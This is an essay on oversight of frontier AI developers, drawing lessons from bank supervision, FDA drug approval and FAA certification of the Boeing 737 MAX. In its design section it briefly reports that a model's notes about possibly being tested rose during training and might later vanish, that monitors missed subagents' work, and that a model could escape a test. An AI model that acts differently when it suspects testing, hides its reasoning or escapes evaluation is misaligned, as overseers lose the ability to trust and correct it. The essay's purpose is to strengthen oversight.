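In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared matched banks that received different amounts of attention from Federal Reserve supervisors. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts and gives extra attention to the largest banks in each. A bank that ranks near the top of its district may therefore get many more hours of supervisors' time than a similar bank that ranks lower in a district full of big banks. The banks with more attention held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

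In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela studied what happened when a regulator closed some of its local field offices. Banks that those offices had supervised paid out cash, relied more on borrowed money and became more likely to fail than similar banks in the same place at the same time. Moving supervision further away seems to have made the banks riskier, although it could have helped if local supervisors had grown too friendly with the banks near them.

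These results favor supervision, and comparisons like these are more persuasive than examples of banks that failed or survived. But neither study tests whether examiners based permanently at a bank do better than examiners who visit often. The studies support close attention from supervisors, which is nearer to Bennett's view than to the popular picture of an inspector who works inside the bank.

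### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

Federal Reserve examiners had access to the bank throughout. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that they had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had done too little to make it fix the faults they identified. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. In late 2021, examiners had criticised its planning for a rush of withdrawals. In 2022 they lowered its rating for governance and began to prepare an enforcement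 agreement, but had not finished it when the bank collapsed. Some staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to lighten the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

A Plebe's Site argues against putting experts inside AI companies, citing three other banks that failed at about that time. It says the banks' regulators missed a basic mismatch between short-term borrowing and long-term lending. At Silicon Valley Bank, the trouble was mostly that examiners acted too slowly on what they saw. That reflects about as badly on supervision, but it calls for a different remedy. More access would not have helped much, but firm deadlines and leaders willing to enforce them might have.

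Tarullo accepts that a few failures prove little about supervision as a whole, but he suspects that similar failures will recur. Supervision of the three largest banks that failed in 2023 was weak for years, under agency leaders appointed by presidents of both parties. He blames the way the job is set up. Congress has never said how safe supervisors should make banks, and senior officials cannot easily tell whether an examiner is doing good work. The officials respond by adding procedures, which discourage examiners from using their judgement, the reason for having examiners at all. Tarullo also cites a report from October 2025 that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30%.

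AI supervisors would have a harder job than bank examiners. Examiners can refer to detailed rules on capital and liquidity, and Tarullo thinks their proper role is to stop banks from undermining the limits on risk that those rules set. Frontier AI has no such rules yet, so a supervisor who objected to a release would be relying largely on personal judgement against a company with far more expertise. AI supervisors would also have less time. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners spent more than a year on weaknesses they had already identified, and an AI developer may release several models in that time.

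### Inspectors who grow too close to the company

Inspectors who spend years in one company may come to see things as its managers do, because they depend on its staff for information, eat lunch with them and may hope to work there later. This is called regulatory capture, and Bennett regards it as the main problem with continuous supervision. Wills thinks the danger is greatest when companies can pay much more than the government does, as frontier AI developers can.

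One common answer is to rotate inspectors. The NRC moves a resident inspector after at most seven years at a site. The OCC lets an examiner lead the team at one large bank for no more than five years, according to Hughes, who suggests three for AI because the technology changes so fast. But each newcomer has to learn the company's systems from scratch, and the flaw METR found at Anthropic is the sort that a newcomer would miss. Few people could take over, either. Charnock and colleagues suggest that where an organisation cannot rotate its embedded evaluators, their colleagues who work elsewhere should regularly review their findings. This seems a sensible compromise, because it brings in a fresh opinion without losing the person who knows the systems.

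Another answer is to restrict where examiners can work next. For one year after they leave the regulator, American law bars certain senior bank examiners from taking paid work at a bank they have examined. The rule is meant to remove the temptation to be lenient towards a future employer, though an examiner with a good offer could wait out the year. An AI developer would also worry that an evaluator might take its secrets to a rival, so Charnock and colleagues would extend the waiting period to competitors. They reject a ban on everyone with past links to the industry, because it would leave too few qualified people, and they put more trust in making evaluators declare their conflicts of interest.

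Governments can also misuse supervisors. An essay in American Affairs, which draws on Conti-Brown and Vanatta's history of bank supervision, points out that governments have used supervision to pursue aims unrelated to sound banks. The discretion that Wills values would let a hostile administration delay one company's model and approve another's with little scrutiny. The Wharton professors would insulate the expert staff from daily politics, but a president who can remove the agency's leaders could still put a lot of pressure on it. Private evaluators avoid this problem, but they lack public authority.

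### A design for AI

Amodei's September 2026 commitment included "ongoing access" for an outside team, with desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. That month, Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wrote about how developers and evaluators could make such arrangements work, dividing the design into seven questions.

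| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions for those agents; whether models are aligned | All three, as a minimum |
| How should they get information? | Systems; staff; documents | All three, with access equal to that of employees doing comparable work |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period; until they have finished; continuously | Continuously |
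| When should they assess? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all four before work starts |
| What should they publish? | Nothing; the fact of the assessment; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
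| Who should hear serious concerns? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; an oversight body; the government | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

Under the recommendation on access, evaluators would by default get any further information they asked for. The developer could refuse only for a specific reason, which it would have to tell them. Evaluators could also sit in on meetings and read internal messages, whereas OpenAI's November terms do not let them read messages on Slack. Charnock and colleagues admit that the presence of outsiders may change how staff behave. Employees might censor themselves or move awkward conversations to a channel that the evaluators cannot see.

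The case for a continuous presence is strong because some warning signs are temporary. During one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model can later stop writing such thoughts down, so an evaluator who arrived only for the final checkpoint might see no trace of them. Company systems also change quickly. METR discovered that Anthropic's monitors were missing the work of subagents (agents that other agents start), and Anthropic fixed the fault in less than 24 hours. An evaluator who had left by then could not have checked whether the fix lasted.

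Charnock and colleagues would let the developer redact sensitive information from the quarterly reports, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The evaluators would list recommendations that the developer had not yet dealt with, and the developer would publish its plans and its reasons for rejecting any of them. Bank examiners' findings, by contrast, are confidential. If Silicon Valley Bank had been required to publish its 31 open findings, its shareholders might have demanded action, but its depositors might also have fled. An AI developer doesn't face that risk because it has no depositors. Publishing an unrepaired security flaw could help attackers, but narrow redactions should prevent that in most cases.

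This design relies heavily on publicity, since the evaluators cannot order the company to do anything. They can take a serious concern to a senior employee and then to the board, both of whom may have reasons to want the model released. Charnock and colleagues want the worst unresolved cases to go to a government body eventually, but expect this to be difficult to arrange while assessments are voluntary. At Silicon Valley Bank, the examiners had legal powers but were slow to use them. Embedded evaluators could spot a danger much more quickly and still be unable to stop the developer from releasing the model.

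## The case for approval before release, as with medicines

Nobody may sell a new medicine until a drug regulator approves it, which gives the regulator a power that embedded evaluators lack. If governments treated frontier AI the same way, a developer would have to hand over its data and show that a model was safe enough before releasing it.

In the United States, a 1906 law let the federal government act only against drugs already on sale. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Since 1962 companies have also had to show that the drug works.

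Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call requiring approval before release "approval regulation". The regulator makes a company run tests before moving to the next stage, and uses the results to decide whether the company can proceed. The company tests carefully because it needs the regulator's consent, and the results give the regulator grounds for a decision.

### One drug application

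Suppose a company wants to sell a new pill for heart failure in the United States. Before giving it to anyone, the company sends the FDA its results from animals, details of how it makes the pill, and a protocol for the first human trial. The protocol sets out who can take part, what dose they will get and what the researchers will measure. The company then waits 30 days, during which the FDA can put the trial on hold. It files a protocol for each later trial too, and must report within seven days any unexpected death that the pill may have caused.

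The trials usually take years and grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. Suppose the protocol for the largest trial names deaths within a year as the main outcome. If the pill makes no difference to deaths but patients report feeling less tired, the company might prefer to talk about tiredness. The FDA has had the protocol since before the trial began, so its reviewers will ask about deaths.

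The final application contains data on each patient as well as the company's averages. FDA statisticians rerun the main analyses and try reasonable alternatives. If the company left out 80 patients who stopped taking the pill, the statisticians can put them back in and see whether the benefit remains. FDA doctors also read the records of patients who died or who left the trial because of side effects.

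Access to a trial's full data can change the conclusion about a drug. In 2000 a medical journal published six months of results from a trial of the arthritis drug Celebrex, which seemed to cause fewer serious ulcers than older painkillers. But the trial had run for longer, and FDA reviewers had the full data, which no longer showed a clear advantage.

While the reviewers work, FDA inspectors visit some of the clinics that ran the trials and compare the patients' records with what the company submitted. Others inspect the factory. For a hard decision, the agency may ask a committee of outside experts to question the company in public. The agency then either approves the drug or sends the company a letter listing what is wrong. A company that receives this letter can run another trial or fix the problems at the factory and apply again.

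### Why applicants rarely refuse access

If a drug company withholds patient data, its drug stays off the market and it loses sales while the patent runs down, so the FDA does not need to fine it or go to court. The company has to prove its case, so a gap in the evidence counts against it. By contrast, when METR found gaps in the data OpenAI had supplied on the Hugging Face attack, it could only point them out, and any further access depended on another invitation.

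Carpenter and Ezell's second reason is that even a rich drug company wants the FDA to trust it. The company earns more from its newest products than from its old ones, partly because of patents, so its profits depend on future approvals. Frontier developers also depend on their next model, so a similar incentive could apply to them.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts approval before release with the fines that technology companies face, which the largest can treat as an ordinary cost. AI Now, a research group critical of those companies, also argues that much of what people know about medicines comes from research that companies paid for because the FDA would not let them sell without it. AI developers have no comparable reason to study their models for the public's benefit.

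The FDA's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale. It often approves a drug on condition that the company does further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of 85 such commitments for drugs approved in 2008, of which companies had fulfilled 26 five years later. A regulator that approved an AI model in return for promises about later monitoring should expect much the same.

A veto means that a company that wants to sell has to submit something inspectors can check. It doesn't guarantee that the company's records are honest. The FDA discovered, for example, that the Indian drugmaker Ranbaxy had submitted false data.

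### Proposals for an AI regulator

Sam Altman proposed a system of this kind to a Senate subcommittee in 2023. He said he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, set tests that a model must pass before release, and require audits by independent experts. The terms OpenAI gave its assessors in November 2026 fall far short of that proposal.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws lessons from the FDA for overseeing foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who worked on it, discussed it in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* and argued that developers should bear the burden of proof. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes two approvals for the largest AI projects, one before training and one before release.

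Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared who does the work in nine American inspection regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies did more of it where the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, claims were expensive to check and outsiders could be harmed. Stein and colleagues would therefore have public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical AI tests, particularly those that need access to a model's internals, and leave most checks of company governance and security to private firms. They think a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. They did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked well, so their comparison is limited evidence of how governments should divide the work.

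### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

An unreleased model can do more harm than an unapproved drug in a company's storeroom, because someone may steal the model or it may escape from a test, as in the Hugging Face attack. A regulator that examined models only just before release would be too late to prevent such harm. Drug law offers a partial solution, since a company also needs the FDA's permission to start human trials. The first of the two approvals in *Certified Safe* would work similarly. But an approval before training has to rest on plans and earlier models, because the new model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested.

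An approved AI model is also harder to define than an approved drug. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can combine evidence from thousands of patients. Developers and their customers keep changing a model by training it further or connecting it to new tools, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that any of these changes can alter its risks. Requiring a new approval for every change would be unworkable, but if no change needed approval, a developer could get a cautious version approved and then relax its restrictions.

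Carpenter and Ezell think the most important difference between drugs and frontier AI may be how well their risks can be measured. Drug regulators mostly know what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have good tests for liver damage and long experience of where it leads. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for frontier AI, or a reliable way to estimate how likely each one is. Testers tend to check for the disasters they can imagine. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, American regulators ran stress tests but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

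AI Now reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It thinks FDA-style approval suits particular uses of AI much better than the underlying general models. By May 2024 the FDA had already authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI or machine learning. A company that sells software for spotting tumours has to say what the software is for, and the FDA can compare its results with those of doctors. The FDA can then weigh the benefit against the harm, as it does when it accepts severe side effects in a cancer drug. A general-purpose model has no single use for which a regulator could do this. AI Now would still make developers provide evidence for the benefits they currently tend to assert without it.

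These objections are strong against a rule requiring developers to prove that a model is safe, but weaker against one requiring them to disclose everything they know about it. The FDA takes up to 60 days to check that an application is complete, and it can refuse to start the review if important parts are missing. An AI regulator could do the same today, keeping a model off the market until the developer submitted its test results, incident records and a monitoring plan, even before experts agreed on a pass mark. AI Now says that documentation requirements alone would be a large step up from present practice. But the regulator would eventually have to decide when to reject a complete application, and documentation requirements would not settle that.

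Carpenter and Ezell allow for this kind of learning. They describe the obstacles they identify as problems that policy might overcome, and note that drug regulation took most of a century to develop. They also see a risk in waiting, because the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from. Congress acted on drugs only after people had died, which is a poor way to regulate a technology whose first serious accident could be very large.

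### Washington's voluntary version

The American government came close to the drug model in 2026, at least in its language. In early May, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) discussed reports that officials were considering a review of new models before release. Hatheway objected that a review without consequences would not be meaningful oversight. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, publicly compared the plan to the FDA.

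The draft order was much milder than the comparison with the FDA suggested. According to Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, companies could choose to give the government access to their most advanced models for 90 days before launch, and a clause ruled out compulsory licensing. President Trump still postponed the signing on the day it was due, saying the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to at most 30 days, as TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) explains, and kept the ban on licensing. A month later Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House adviser on AI, confirmed there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

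Some critics thought the government had created a licence anyway. In July the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, pointed out that export controls had made Anthropic's Claude Fable unavailable for weeks, and that OpenAI had reportedly delayed a model at the White House's request. Outsiders did not know what had made these models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. In August the administration finished a framework for the reviews, which it planned to use to exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). By September it had still not published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

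Cato's complaint is a good one, even for people who want stricter regulation than Cato does. A drug company can read the FDA's guidance before it designs a trial, and after an approval the public can read much of the reviewers' reasoning. Under the White House's arrangement, officials can hold up a product, which is the drawback of a licence, but a developer can decline the review and withhold its data, so the arrangement lacks a licence's main benefit.

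### User fees and the review clock

A regulator with a veto can also do harm by being slow. In 1991 the FDA took 33 months on average to review a drug, and patients with AIDS had been protesting about delays for years. Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies pay a fee with each application, and in return the FDA spends the money on reviewers and commits to deadlines. By 2001 the average had fallen to 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

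The FDA's fee for an application with new clinical data was about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year. The agency aims to finish 90% of standard reviews within ten months and 90% of priority reviews within six. Priority reviews are for drugs that could be a significant advance against a serious disease. For a drug with a new active ingredient, those periods start after a 60-day check for completeness, so the company waits about a year for a standard review or about eight months for a priority review. If the FDA misses a target, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides.

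Congress has to renew the fees every five years. The current programme, the seventh, expires at the end of September 2027. The FDA began work on the next one with a public meeting in July 2025, and it has to send Congress its recommendations by 15 January 2027.

Company fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, and the agency negotiates its targets with the companies. AI Now thinks this gives the industry too much leverage, particularly because the FDA has to account to the companies for how it spends the money. Stein and colleagues still suggest funding AI regulation with both fees and public money. A $5 million fee would mean little to a frontier developer, and the regulator will need to pay enough to hire people those developers also want. The deadlines that come with the fees are more worrying.

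### Approvals just before the deadline

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, published a study of these deadlines with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Using data on new drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, they found that after the 1992 law, approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

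Those figures are much less precise than they look. Companies withdraw few drugs, so the range of plausible values (the 95% confidence interval) for withdrawals ran from 1.3 times to nearly 28 times. FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study had put some drugs in the wrong group and their own data showed no significant difference. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and said the pattern remained.

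The researchers also could not assign drugs to deadlines at random, so the study's result may partly reflect difficult drugs taking longer to review and reaching the deadline more often. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the comparison group included drugs that overran their deadlines, which were presumably difficult too.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with a broader set of safety problems, adding safety alerts to withdrawals and severe warnings. They again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that those drugs had more problems later. Their evidence from the FDA's expert committees suggested that this happened because deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review. This study makes the pattern harder to dismiss as an accident of a few withdrawals. But one of its four authors had also worked on the first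 study, so it is only partly an independent check, and it too compared drugs that may have differed in other ways.

Regulators seem to hurry even when no law tells them to. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.64% of approvals, compared with about 8% if they were spread evenly. Approvals also jumped at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these periods had significantly more reports of hospital admissions, life-threatening reactions and deaths, and the link was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most.

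The main strength of this evidence is its range of countries, because American fee deadlines cannot explain a rush before a Chinese or Japanese holiday. But the study cannot show that a particular drug would have been safer with another month of review. Companies may also time their applications so that the drugs approved in December differ from those approved in June. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly through the year, or holding some drugs from busy periods for a second review before final approval.

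### The cost of waiting

None of these studies counts the patients who would have suffered if the FDA had taken longer. Such patients are hard to count because someone who dies before a drug arrives does not appear in any report about it. A regulator who approves a bad drug may face a hearing in Congress, but few people notice when a good drug comes a year late.

In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster reviews under the user fee law had given patients benefits worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that patients had lost at most about 56,000 years of life to drugs that companies later withdrew. The first estimate relies on some strong assumptions to convert economic gains into years of life. Still, review deadlines may have done more good than harm, even if they do lead to more approvals of dangerous drugs.

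Regulators can sometimes save time without reducing safety. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) highlights research on the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy programme, which gives companies with promising drugs for serious diseases more advice from experienced staff during their trials. Amitabh Chandra and colleagues found that the programme shortened late-stage development by 23%, without a detectable increase in safety problems. This is encouraging for AI because it suggests that a regulator who follows development closely can decide sooner.

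Opponents of an AI licence argue that delay would do even more harm than it does in medicine. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* claims that holding up one model could slow progress across the whole economy, and that large companies would survive the delays while start-ups, universities and open-source developers could not. The argument about smaller developers is the stronger one, though a rule that applied only to the most expensive models would spare most of them. The argument about the economy is somewhat overstated, because people waiting for a new model can keep using the old one, which is usually only a few months behind, whereas a patient with an untreatable disease has nothing while the FDA deliberates.

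Even so, AI regulators could not copy the FDA's timetable. A developer that releases a model every few months would have its next one ready before a ten-month review of the last had finished.

### How long AI evaluators get

Today, too little time for testing is the more common problem. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. SecureBio got four business days with Astra in 2026, which fits that account.

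| Review or test | Time | What happens when the time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| FDA standard review, new active ingredient | 10 months after a 60-day check | The drug stays off the market until the FDA decides |
| FDA priority review, new active ingredient | 6 months after a 60-day check | The same |
| White House draft order, May 2026 | 90 days, voluntary | The developer may release the model |
| White House order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days, voluntary | The developer may release the model |
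| AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard | Often 20 business days or more | The standard cannot delay a release |
| SecureBio's test of Astra, 2026 | 4 business days | SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its work |

The comparison makes AI testing look better than it is, because FDA reviewers spend their ten months checking experiments that the company has already finished, often over several years. SecureBio had to run its own experiments in four days. Developers also test their own models, sometimes at length, but outside evaluators seldom get the full results to check.

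The last column matters more than the number of days. An FDA reviewer who runs out of time can leave the drug off the market and accept some criticism for missing a target. When an AI evaluator runs out of time, the developer can release the model anyway. AI evaluators therefore need a rule that stops developers from giving them too little time, unlike the FDA's deadlines, which are meant to keep a regulator from taking too long. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, cites a proposal for a minimum period of testing before release, with access for outside researchers and auditors. A minimum of 20 business days would delay a release by about four weeks at most, and by less if the developer gave the evaluators access while finishing its own tests.

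## The case for letting the manufacturer's engineers do the checking, as with aircraft

FDA reviewers can rerun a drug company's analyses because the agency employs enough statisticians and doctors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has far fewer engineers than the companies it regulates, and those companies' engineers know the aircraft best. The FAA therefore delegates, letting some of those engineers make official findings under its supervision.

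The argument has some appeal for AI because a developer's engineers know how they trained a model, which tests went badly and what the monitors cover. Unlike METR at Anthropic, they would not have to learn the company's systems first. However, METR found flaws that Anthropic's own engineers had missed.

### How the FAA certifies a design

A company that wants to sell a new airliner first agrees with the FAA on the certification basis, the list of safety rules that the design must meet. If the aircraft has a feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA can add special conditions. The company then writes a plan that sets out how it will show compliance with each rule, for example by a test or a calculation, and who will check the result.

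One rule requires the wing to bear one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service, for at least three seconds, without breaking. The company builds a wing for the test, and an inspector compares it with the drawings, because testing a stronger wing would not show whether the one on sale meets the rule. *Inspection and tests*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids the company to change the wing without permission between that comparison and the FAA's test. AI evaluators usually have no such protection, since a developer can keep training a model after they test a checkpoint.

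The same rule requires the company to allow any inspection, flight test or ground test that the FAA needs to determine compliance. The company's pilots fly the aircraft first and report their results. The FAA can then require more flights, often flown by its own pilots.

If the FAA finds that the design meets the rules, it issues a type certificate. A production certificate covers manufacturing, and the Code of Federal Regulations lets the FAA inspect the factory, its technical data and its suppliers. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

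### Why the FAA delegates

In the 1940s, the FAA's predecessor began appointing private individuals to do some of its certification work. The aircraft industry grew quickly in the 1950s and the agency was short of staff, so it started authorising companies to help certify small aircraft, according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). That rule created the present system.

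A company with this authorisation sets up a unit that reports to the FAA. The company pays the unit's members, but they act for the FAA when they check designs and test results. Private certifiers of ships or medical devices at least work for a different firm from the one they inspect. The FAA calls delegation "a privilege, not a right", and it can take back some or all of the work.

The FAA is supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep new or safety-critical features for its own engineers. *Organization Designation Authorization*, a guide by the law firm Adams and Reese, explains that the FAA reviews the work of the manufacturer's engineers, and that the FAA itself issues the type certificate only if it agrees with their conclusions.

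By 2018, however, four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. In 2015 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General had reported that the FAA had no thorough way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee delegated work.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the twelfth new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with the Airbus A320neo, and it wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Across Southwest's orders and options, the discount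 could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on only one. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down even if the nose was not too high.

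On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. House investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. According to Insurance Journal's (2020) report on a timeline by the inspector general, some of the FAA's flight-test staff did know that MCAS now worked over a wider range. So the FAA had part of the information but did not pass it to the officials who approved the removal.

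Communication within Boeing was poor too. After redesigning MCAS, the company did not reanalyse what would happen if the system failed. The MAX's chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, told House investigators that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, false readings set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

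### What Boeing's authorised staff knew

The House committee documented four occasions on which Boeing employees who were meant to represent the FAA failed to do so.

| When | What authorised staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| From 2012 | A Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic"; FAA guidance assumes 4 seconds | At least four of them knew, and the committee found no evidence that any told the FAA |
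| June 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a new function might mean more certification work and training | One agreed to the plan, and the committee found no evidence that the FAA heard of it |
| June 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly and might respond to false sensor readings | One raised the concern with colleagues, who dismissed it, and did not tell the FAA |
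| August 2017 | An alert meant to warn pilots that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | One agreed to put off the repair until 2020 and did not tell the FAA |

One of the authorised staff had also asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. So engineers at Boeing had noticed the weakness behind both crashes about three years before the first one. This supports the main argument for delegation, that the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. But they told their colleagues and not the FAA.

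People could have kept most of this silence without lying. Boeing said it had no duty to give the FAA the documents that recorded the simulator result, and the committee accepted that some of the omissions broke no rule. The authorised staff also had reason to keep quiet. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The inspector general found evidence of such pressure at Boeing in the same period, though Insurance Journal noted that none of the cases directly involved the MAX.

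In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The committee concluded that the FAA should have kept some of the delegated tasks. But it also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for example over the MAX's rudder cables, so keeping a decision inside the agency would not have guaranteed a better one.

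The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, but the DOT Office of Inspector General, a less partisan source, reached similar conclusions in 2021. It found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's authorised staff were not independent enough. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Better enforcement of the old rules would therefore not have been enough.

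### The 2020 reforms

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it might fail. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA also approves new members of the authorised units, and the law prohibits supervisors from interfering with their work.

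The disclosure rule is probably the most important of these changes, because Boeing's staff no longer decide whether the FAA would want to know about something like MCAS. The act's effect on pressure within Boeing is less clear. The act required a review by outside experts, and in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, the FAA Expert Panel reported that some of Boeing's authorised staff still doubted they could report a safety problem without retaliation.

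The FAA's supervision of Boeing's factories also remained weak. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found those processes ineffective.

The FAA has kept more of the design review for itself since the crashes. It certified another version, the MAX-7, on 3 August 2026. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, the safety assessments and how pilots would respond. The review took almost a decade, though part of the delay came from a redesign of the engines' anti-ice system.

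The FAA has been more willing to return the final check on finished aircraft to Boeing. It had stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, reports that officials tried to restore this power in 2023. The inspector general criticized them for having no objective criteria and for basing their case for the 787 on three inspections.

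The FAA delegated more carefully the second time. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years. From September, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" in both sets of weeks, and returned the job to Boeing from 20 July 2026.

Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test whether Boeing's staff were more lenient than the FAA's. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing them, and the check only covers whether an aircraft matches its approved design. The MAX aircraft that crashed had a dangerous design that the FAA had approved, so this comparison is little help in deciding whether Boeing's staff should approve designs.

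### The defenders' reply

Defenders of delegation point to aviation's safety record. From 2010 to 2018, airlines in the United States had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights, while manufacturers did much of the certification work. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, cited that record to foreign regulators two months after the Ethiopian crash.

The safety record is impressive, but it is weak evidence for delegation in particular, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also improved safety. A count of deaths on American airlines leaves out both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines flying an aircraft the FAA had certified.

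The argument from scale is harder to answer. View from the Wing puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 to 45,000. The FAA could not repeat all of Boeing's work, and regulators in other countries delegate for the same reason. Scale justifies letting Boeing approve routine parts, but the FAA did not need to repeat all that work to closely examine one new system that could override the pilots.

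Even that requires enough people to know where to look. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only 47 employees, according to World of Aviation's report on the 2021 audit.

### Could AI developers' staff do the same?

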